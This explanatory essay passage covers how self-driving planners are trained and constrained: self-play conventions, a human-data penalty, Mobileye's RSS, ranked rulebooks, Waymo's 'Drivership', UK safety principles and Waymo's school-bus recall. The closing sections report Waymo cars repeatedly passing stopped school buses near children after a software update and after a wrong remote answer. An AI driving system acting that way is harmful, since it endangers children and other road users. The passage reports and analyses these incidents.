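Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road with no centre line, and each must move to its own right or its own left. If both go right or both go left, they pass and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they crash and get 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy goes right. Against a copy of itself, going right has an expected reward of $p$ and going left has an expected reward of $1-p$, so training pushes the policy further towards whichever side it already favours.

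Population A happens to start out going right 52% of the time and ends up always going right, while population B starts at 48% and ends up always going left. Each population's cars pass every test against their own copies. When a car from A meets a car from B, both steer towards the same side of the road and crash.

When two fleets have learned opposite conventions, cars in the smaller fleet crash more often. If B's cars go left and make up 1% of the traffic, and A's cars go right and make up the rest, a B car crashes in 99% of its meetings and an A car in only 1%. Real drivers would usually brake in time, so many of these crashes would become stand-offs. B's perfect record in simulation doesn't reveal either problem, and more self-play only strengthens its habit of going left. Randomising the drivers' temperaments doesn't help, because patient and impatient B drivers all go left. A single-agent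 planner with recordings of A's traffic would go right from the start.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) make the same point about which side of the road to drive on. They add that copies of a policy may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because each can rely on the other to behave as it would.

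In practice, designers decide in advance which side of the road cars drive on. Gigaflow rewards cars for facing the way their lane runs. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report that left-hand driving emerged without explicit supervision in *TerraZero*, Applied Intuition's self-play system, but their simulator penalises driving against the lane directions in the map, which already determine the side of the road.

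It is harder to get these policies to follow priority at junctions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car at a stop line on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The reward contained no penalty for ignoring stop lines, so the copies had found another way to settle who goes first. If a human were driving the car on the side road, they would expect to wait, and the policy-driven car on the main road might wait too.

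Fleets from different companies could disagree in the same way. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a filmed stand-off between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, but does not link it to how any of them was trained.

### A penalty for driving unlike people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's remedy needs only a little human driving. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recordings, then froze it as a reference policy $\tau$. During self-play, the new policy $\pi$ loses reward whenever its choices differ from the reference:

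$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(o_t,a_t)-\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

$$D_{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a\tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here $r(o_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two policies choose each action with the same probability. It grows large when $\pi$ rarely does what people usually do.

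On the narrow road, suppose people go right 99% of the time and a policy from population B does so 1% of the time. The divergence is then 4.5. With $\lambda=0.06$, one of the values Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried, the penalty is 0.27 per meeting, against a reward of 1 for passing safely. A lone B car among other B cars would still keep left, because it would crash if it switched sides. But the penalty can change which convention forms during training. Policies now learn to keep right if they start out going right more than 43% of the time, instead of 50%. B started at 48%, so with the penalty it would have learned the human convention. In this example, the left-hand convention can still form unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13.

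Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested their policies on 10,000 unseen scenes, either among copies of the same policy or among human drivers replayed from recordings. They also trained policies that controlled a single car among replayed drivers.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed people | Goals reached among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
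| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Single car among replays | 13.2% | 19.5% | 71.7% |
| Single car among replays, with penalty | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

Policies trained with plain self-play collided three times as often when driving among replayed human drivers as among copies of themselves. Adding the penalty nearly halved the collisions with the human drivers. On the training scenes, a penalty with $\lambda=0.06$ also brought the cars' paths about 60% closer to the human ones, while the share of goals reached fell by one percentage point.

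Practice among other learners did not always give better results in the table. When tested among replayed drivers without the penalty, the car trained alone among such drivers reached more goals and had fewer collisions than the self-play car. With the penalty, it reached fewer goals than the self-play car but still had fewer collisions. However, this test favours the car trained alone. Replayed drivers never react, so a car that has learned to expect others to adjust a little will sometimes hit one, and a replayed car may run into the back of anything in its way. Real drivers would avoid some of those collisions.

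Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea with 20 billion training steps, up from 140 million, and separately counted the collisions that the tested car caused. When the other road users replayed recorded human movements, a car trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding thirty minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%. A leading imitation method reached 1.6% with 52 days of recordings. The penalty also made the car leave the road more often, with the share of scenes rising from 0.6% to 1.4% with 30 minutes of data.

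Plain self-play had also improved a great deal. Its total collision rate among replayed human road users was 2.7%, compared with 27.3% in the 2024 test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer reward penalises collisions and the newer test always puts the policy in the car that made the recording. But they suggest that much of the original gap came from weak training and an overly simple reward, and only part from driving conventions that differ from people's.

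### From the simulator to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they worked entirely in simulation, and that claims about real roads will require methods for transferring the policy to a car. Gigaflow's drivers also receive exact positions and road outlines, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply, according to *Pictura* (2026). *Pictura* therefore trains by self-play on simplified camera-like views.

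Sisask and colleagues want to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, whose streets they used as the training map, but they judge its collision and off-road rates too high. On one set of CARLA routes it scored about 30, against Gigaflow's 93. At some red lights it swung into the oncoming lane, because the stop line and the penalty tied to it covered only the policy's own lane. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of simulated driving, so the shortfall is only weak evidence against the method. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report an open-source version that matches Gigaflow's benchmark results.

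No robotaxi company appears to have said that it trains its cars by self-play. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo and Waabi use simulated worlds, but simulated traffic can also be made up of recordings or cars that follow rules. The clearest statement from industry is *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by PlusAI, which makes driverless-truck software. It describes simulated drivers that learn to let others merge without being programmed to. PlusAI then makes their task harder, for instance by telling 60% of them to change lanes at the same moment, and trains its truck-driving system on the results. PlusAI publishes no figures on how much this helps. The system also draws on more than 7 million miles of human driving, and a separate safety layer checks each path it proposes before the truck follows it.

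## Rules of fault and shared expectations in place of a single score

PlusAI's trucks follow a learned path only after a separate safety layer has checked it. Such a check needs a standard other than the score the planner maximises, because a path can score well while leaving other people worse off. Tort law already has such a standard for human drivers. Its duty of care requires anyone whose actions could harm others to take reasonable care, and a driver who has done so is not automatically to blame if a crash follows.

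Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned that duty into formulas in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly or take right of way that nobody has given. Drivers should also be careful where they cannot see far, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

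They want formulas partly because test driving can't show that a car is safe enough. They put the human fatality rate at about one death per million hours of driving and think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing a car for a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and a car that kills someone once in a billion hours on average would still have a 37% chance of finishing that test without a death. The test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software, because other road users may respond differently to the new behaviour. A simulator has the same weakness, since it may predict accidents well for one policy but leave out how people react to an odd manoeuvre that only the next policy makes.

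### A safe following distance

RSS calculates how far a car should stay behind another by imagining a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

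Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² as it does, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 m while responding and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel.

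A shorter gap counts as a dangerous situation, and the rear car must then make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate within the limit until its response time is over, then must brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. On a single-lane road, a car that always does this never hits the car in front. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation, which starts when the gap falls to $d_{\min}$, and that gap is by definition long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of this part of RSS, for cars moving along a lane, in a theorem-proving program.

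Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and sideways, and how they must respond depends on which distance became unsafe last. A driver who starts to cut in just ahead of another car is already too close along the road, so the danger begins when the sideways gap becomes unsafe, and the driver has to stop moving sideways. If every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, there are no collisions.

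Under RSS, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This avoids the growth in computation that restricted Fisac and colleagues' game to one other driver. This method works only because the car's duties never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

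### What RSS assumes about other drivers

The guarantee that a car will not hit the one in front holds only if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than the formula allows. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a rear car braking at only 4 m/s² hits it at 6.3 m/s. The rear car could probably brake harder than this guaranteed minimum, so it might still stop in time, but the proof no longer ensures that it will.

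Other crashes are outside the car's control. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and it can avoid that position only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that the car will never cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye paper, also makes its guarantee conditional on everyone following the rules. When another driver breaks the rules, RSS still requires the car to get out of the way if it can do so without endangering anyone else. The car plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will keep moving in the same way.

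RSS sets limits on what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do instead of forecasting what they will do. It assigns them duties without modelling their goals, and nobody computes a best response. Mobileye's planner still estimates the long-term value of each action and looks for the highest, but RSS rules out actions that would put the car at fault. A defender of the textbook agent could therefore call the planner an ordinary utility maximiser with fewer actions to choose from.

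### Caution and the choice of numbers

A fault rule can easily make a car too cautious. One reading of the duty of care would forbid the car to affect anybody, so it could change lanes only if no other driver had to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this reading because the car would block traffic. RSS lets the car merge ahead of a driver who then has to slow down, provided that driver has enough room to do so safely. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as combining an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with permission to drive assertively.

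That permission is limited at motorway speeds. If the driver behind takes a full second to respond and the other numbers stay the same, a car merging at 20 metres per second has to leave her 56.5 m, and dense traffic seldom has gaps that long. In the earlier merging example, the driver was only slightly behind the automated car, which used the follower model and merged because it predicted that she would brake. Under RSS, the car would have to wait until she had dropped back.

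Long gaps also attract other drivers, as happened with the taxis in the first example. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too close is at fault, but the taxi still has to fall back to restore a safe distance. Drivers can therefore still learn to cut in front of taxis, even when the blame is assigned correctly.

The amount of caution depends heavily on the numbers in the formula. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps both cars at 20 metres per second.

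| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

Some of these numbers describe the car itself and can be measured, but the car can't know how hard the one in front is able to brake, so that limit has to be assumed. A high limit protects against more cases but leads to very defensive driving, and in the extreme the car treats everyone ahead as if they were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, because the numbers determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. I think this is right, but it means the proof can't establish how much risk is reasonable, only what follows once somebody has decided.

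RSS also covers only part of good driving. Hawasly and colleagues call its requirements weak because they come from vehicle physics and basic limits on visibility. The researchers want to express more of the Highway Code, which is difficult because its rules have exceptions, sometimes conflict and need interpreting in context. Under Rule 163, for instance, an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible but not cut in. Waiting longer avoids cutting in but delays the return, and the rule doesn't specify how much distance is enough.

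### Rules in order of priority

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) addresses such conflicts by ranking the rules. The method was developed at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. An outcome is the whole course of events, including everyone else's movements. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the energy of an impact.

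A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule. The designer does not have to rank every pair of rules, so the rulebook may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

The example is a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. In the table, a 1 means that the path breaks the rule.

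| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on towards the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between and are not ranked against each other. B, C and D are better than A because they get past the obstacle. C is better than D because it is shorter and they tie on everything else. But B can't be ranked against C or D, because B keeps to its lane while the other two leave more clearance.

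No utility function can represent this ranking exactly. Neither B nor C is better, so they would need the same number, and so would B and D. C and D would then have the same number too, although C is better than D. B and C are therefore not tied. If they were, B should be better than D, which is slightly worse than C, but it is not.

A defender of utility theory can reply that the car has to take one of the paths, so somebody must complete the ranking. If lane keeping comes before clearance, the order is B, C, D, A, and the paths can have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If clearance comes first, the order is C, D, B, A, and a different set of numbers works. Censi and colleagues accept this. In their approach, developers add priorities until every outcome is ranked, and the planner uses the completed ranking. They prove that adding a priority, adding a new rule at the very bottom, or merging two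 rules of equal rank into a weighted sum never reverses a preference already in the rulebook.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) shows how to turn a completed ranking of rules into a reward. Satisfying a rule earns a bonus that grows exponentially with the rule's priority. In one illustration the growth factor is 2.01. With three rules, the bonuses would be in the ratio 4.04 to 2.01 to 1, so the top bonus would exceed the other two combined. An ordinary planner can then maximise the total without sacrificing a higher rule to satisfy lower ones.

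This reply has a mathematical limit. Suppose one rule measures harm and another measures delay, both on continuous scales, and any reduction in harm outweighs any delay. The ranking is complete, but no utility function represents it. Each level of harm would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the values for different delays, and there are more levels of harm than non-overlapping stretches. A computer that stores harm to a fixed number of digits avoids this problem, so the reply largely succeeds for engineers.

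The rulebook mainly adds a division of labour between regulators and manufacturers. Censi and colleagues want national or international regulation to set the safety and liability priorities after public debate, and manufacturers to make the remaining choices. A utility function could encode the same decisions, but its weights would not show which the public had made and which an engineer had added so that the car could drive.

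### A harder crash to avoid being at fault

Putting fault into the ranking can change which vehicle a car hits. Censi and colleagues gave their test car's planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane. Both were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a crash.

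When the planner had a single rule against collisions, which scored them by the car's expected speed at impact, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the oncoming lane because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When a rule against crashes that were the car's own fault ranked above the rule against other crashes, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. From the figures given, I calculate an impact at about 4 metres per second.

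The second choice spares a driver who has done nothing wrong, and a car that swerved into people in their proper lane would be hard to trust. But it results in a faster collision so that the car can avoid blame. At higher speeds, under the same ranking, the car would choose a fatal crash caused by someone else over a minor one it caused itself. Designers could limit this by ranking severe injury above fault. Censi and colleagues' example captures the priority that RSS gives to fault but includes none of the distances RSS uses to decide who is at fault, although they say it fully captures the idea of RSS.

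Strict priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Pulling away from the kerb always carries a slightly higher chance of a collision than staying parked, so a car that compares its expected violations rule by rule, starting with collisions, never leaves. RSS avoids this by ignoring events outside its assumptions, such as a car ahead stopping instantly. A rulebook needs a similar cut-off, and whoever sets it decides how much risk to accept for a passenger's journey.

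A rulebook handles unusual scenes better than a list of prohibitions does. Censi and colleagues never treat a situation as impossible, so when every path breaks some rule, the car can still look for the least bad one. But it can compare paths only by what its rules measure. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. A car with only those would have no reason to slow down for a nervous horse, because they leave out rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

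The ranking also doesn't predict how other drivers will respond. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, account for both in games where each player has a ranked list of preferences. They look for an equilibrium in which no player gives up a more important preference for a less important one. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses games in which each player's ranking may be incomplete, as in a rulebook. Ranked rules can therefore replace utility functions in multi-party models as well as single-agent ones.

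### What road users expect of each other

Written rules cannot cover all the courtesies of traffic, many of which depend on local custom. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, start instead from what road users expect of one another. They call good driving "Drivership", which they define as behaving as a considerate member of the road community should, as far as is feasible. The definition applies equally to people and machines. Four of the paper's seven main authors work at Waymo and the others at universities.

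Fraade-Blanar and colleagues separate three kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what people will do, which come mostly from experience. Normative expectations are beliefs about what people ought to do. Both terms come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who adds that normative expectations are mutual, meaning each person expects others to conform and believes that others expect the same of them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues add "furtherance" expectations, which concern what people could do to improve the road system.

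After a minor collision on a motorway, for example, a driver might expect from experience that the other driver will leave without stopping, though both ought to pull onto the shoulder. Leaving at the next exit might be better still, because a car stopped on the shoulder can cause a second crash. Drivership rests on the normative expectations that most of society shares, within the limits of physics and technology. It can change over time as campaigns and research turn better practices into duties.

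The probabilities $\pi_j$ in the first section describe what other drivers do, so they capture only empirical expectations. Recorded traffic can show that many people speed, but not that others think they shouldn't. A planner that learns by imitating these drivers will copy the speeding unless its designers add the norm separately.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues divide good driving into safety-centred behaviour, which directly affects the chance of injury, and socially aware behaviour, which does not clearly affect it. The two parts are in effect a short rulebook that ranks safety first. Courtesy never makes up for unsafe driving, but a driver can fall short on courtesy and still meet the standard.

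To measure this, they propose comparing a car with reference models, computer models of how a good driver would behave. They describe two in detail. One, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. Researchers fit it to recordings of such drivers, then put the model and the automated car through the same simulated conflicts and compare how well each avoids a crash. A model of all drivers would include drunk and distracted ones, so it would represent how people can be expected to drive rather than how they should drive.

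The other model, Surprise, measures how much a car's braking or lane changes would surprise the people around it. It compares what the car did with a prediction of what it would do, or measures how much a new observation changes the prediction. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reason that most conflicts start when someone does something others did not expect. But the result must depend on whose predictions the model uses. The Waymo that pulled away early startled Marc Schreiber because he had learned that Waymos wait. A model that based its predictions on the habits of human drivers might have given the same move a low surprise score.

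For traffic law, one proposal is to test whether the car can follow the rules and then monitor how often it breaks them in service. The proposal does not require a perfect record, because a driver sometimes has to break a rule to avoid a crash or follow a police officer's instructions.

A company would use the results in its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would give most attention to events that combine bad driving with a risk of harm. A rude manoeuvre that endangers nobody need not be a safety concern, and a serious crash may count as a reasonable risk if the car behaved properly. Drivership resembles RSS in judging a driver by conduct and not only by outcomes.

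The paper is a proposal and doesn't report how any car scores. It also leaves hard cases open. For instance, people disagree about whether it is acceptable to talk on a hands-free phone while driving, so there is no settled norm to measure against. There is probably no settled norm for situations few people have encountered, either. A company that chooses its own reference models also has some freedom to choose ones that suit its cars. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues say that the public and policymakers should help establish the norms, but they don't give either the final say.

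### The "careful and competent" driver in British law

Britain has given that decision to ministers and Parliament. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself both safely, meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the Secretary of State to publish the principles for judging this. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

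This is a normative standard, in Drivership's terms. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), a government press release, confirms that it is higher than the standard of the average driver. The government also commissioned discussions with the public about what careful and competent driving means, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Asking people is a sensible way to find a norm, since traffic recordings don't contain it.

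The UK government published ten draft principles for automated vehicles on 17 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, vehicles should, among other things, follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave in ways that other road users understand and interact safely with all of them. Under the sixth principle, they should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet cut injuries to car occupants from 100 to 40 a year but raised injuries to cyclists from 10 to 20. A score that added up injuries would improve from 110 to 60, but the cyclists would have good grounds to object under the draft. A utility function could penalise such shifts, but someone would first have to recognise that the total hides them.

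The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical targets, so it leaves open the figures that RSS needs, such as how hard a careful driver should expect the car ahead to brake. It may also conflict with RSS over merging. RSS permits a merge that makes another driver slow down safely, while the Highway Code tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes others slow down. A car that followed the Highway Code rule strictly would be as timid as the one Mobileye's engineers wanted to avoid. In its statement *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, the technology industry's trade association, supports a standard without numerical targets but asks the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context.

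An open standard can apply in situations that no rule foresaw, because one can always ask what a careful and competent driver would have done. But it is hard to specify the answer in advance in a form that a computer can test. UN rules for automated lane keeping already include two models of a skilled driver's reactions, one of them named after the careful and competent driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), cited by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, compared both models with recorded human drivers and found that neither matched how people avoid crashes. The "careful and competent" model generally reacted later than the human drivers, and the other reacted earlier. One might want a careful driver to react earlier than ordinary people, but a model that reacts later is hard to defend.

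In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne explain why their law firm, which represents injured people, wants firmer wording in the draft. The firm objects that being "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people sounds weaker than the Act's own standard. It also wants vehicles to be required to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only to "seek to" minimise it.

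They note that the draft concentrates on the period before vehicles are on the road. The principles could still matter afterwards. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that the Act requires an annual assessment of how far the self-driving fleet's performance is consistent with them. The government's consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, adds that a regulator might consider the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

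The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles are not yet in force. techUK reports that the Department for Transport will now analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. A further consultation on the wider rules should follow around the turn of the year. The government plans to have the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027, according to UK Parliament's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

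## Waymo and stopped school buses: what counts as the agent

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the test is whether a vehicle drives safely and legally. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arms, the hinged signs on its side, because children may be crossing the road. Since 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses, including after the company updated their software. Who made the mistake and what would count as correcting it depend on whether the agent is one car, the program that all the cars run, or the whole company.

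### From the first inquiry to the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a news report about an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety driver approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA knew of only this incident but judged that similar ones had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

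School districts had recorded several cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's district reported six between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. In a November 2025 letter, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents.

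Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

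By then the company had already changed the software. Its engineers had found a fault in October, and the company rolled out the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Because the fleet was running both the old and new versions during the rollout, some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated.

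Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so no car had to go to a workshop.

### A rule about staying out of the way

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

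A new forecast can make the car pass a stopped school bus without any change to the car's objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car loses 10 points for blocking a priority vehicle and 6 for passing a bus with its stop arm out. If $q$ is the estimated probability that waiting would block a priority vehicle, the car loses $10q$ points on average by waiting and 6 by passing, so it waits as long as $q$ is below 60%. A new prediction program that raises the estimate at a bus stop from 30% to 70% makes the car drive on.

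The mistake came from considering another party's aims. A planner that treated the bus only as an obstacle would not have tried to avoid delaying it. Modelling other road users' intentions helped cars merge in the earlier examples, but here a wrong guess about an intention led the planner to override a plain rule. After Waymo's correction, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. This resembles a priority in one of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, where no forecast about blocking traffic could outweigh the duty to stop.

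The fault explains only some of the violations. Most cars received the August version in mid-September, but Atlanta's cases began in May and Austin's in August. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Its engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in such events, which implies that some were already occurring. The company had also been making its cars more assertive, but the recall report does not list that as a cause.

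### The violations continue

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four more violations between 11 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. That is fewer than one a week since the November letter, so the update may have helped. However, the numbers are small and the period includes the school holidays. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026), children were visible in seven of the first 22 recordings. Waymo and the district also jointly collected data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was a separate difficulty.

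The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, began its own investigation. It later took up another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). The safety researcher Phil Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall did not fully fix the problem.

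On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. NHTSA said it did so because most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

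Both statements could be true if the fix partly worked. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 10 weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the 40 school weeks afterwards. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2 a week to 0.75. If the fleet was also growing, the drop per mile would be even larger. NHTSA's notice establishes that the problem continued after the update, but it gives no count, so we can't tell from it how common the problem remained.

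Waymo's measure has gaps too. A citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. Still, if Waymo's cars met stopped school buses in Austin as often as before, several months without a citation there would be real progress, because every school bus in Austin has cameras.

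Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Checking this claim requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as how many they passed. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle.

### The question sent to Michigan

In at least one violation, a remote assistance worker gave the car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs the events of 12 January from video. An empty Waymo in Austin approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question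 "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and then a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed.

If the agent is the car, the answer from Michigan was an observation, like a reading from a faulty sensor. A car might quite reasonably have acted on it. Suppose it began 90% sure that the signals were active and expected the staff to be right 99% of the time. By the belief formula for a partly observed process, the chance that the signals were active falls after a "No" to

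$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx 8\%$$

Whether 8% is low enough depends on how the designers weigh a delay against the danger to a child. A car with a 1% threshold would have waited or asked again. The same evidence can therefore point to a careless answer or to a car that gave the answer too much weight.

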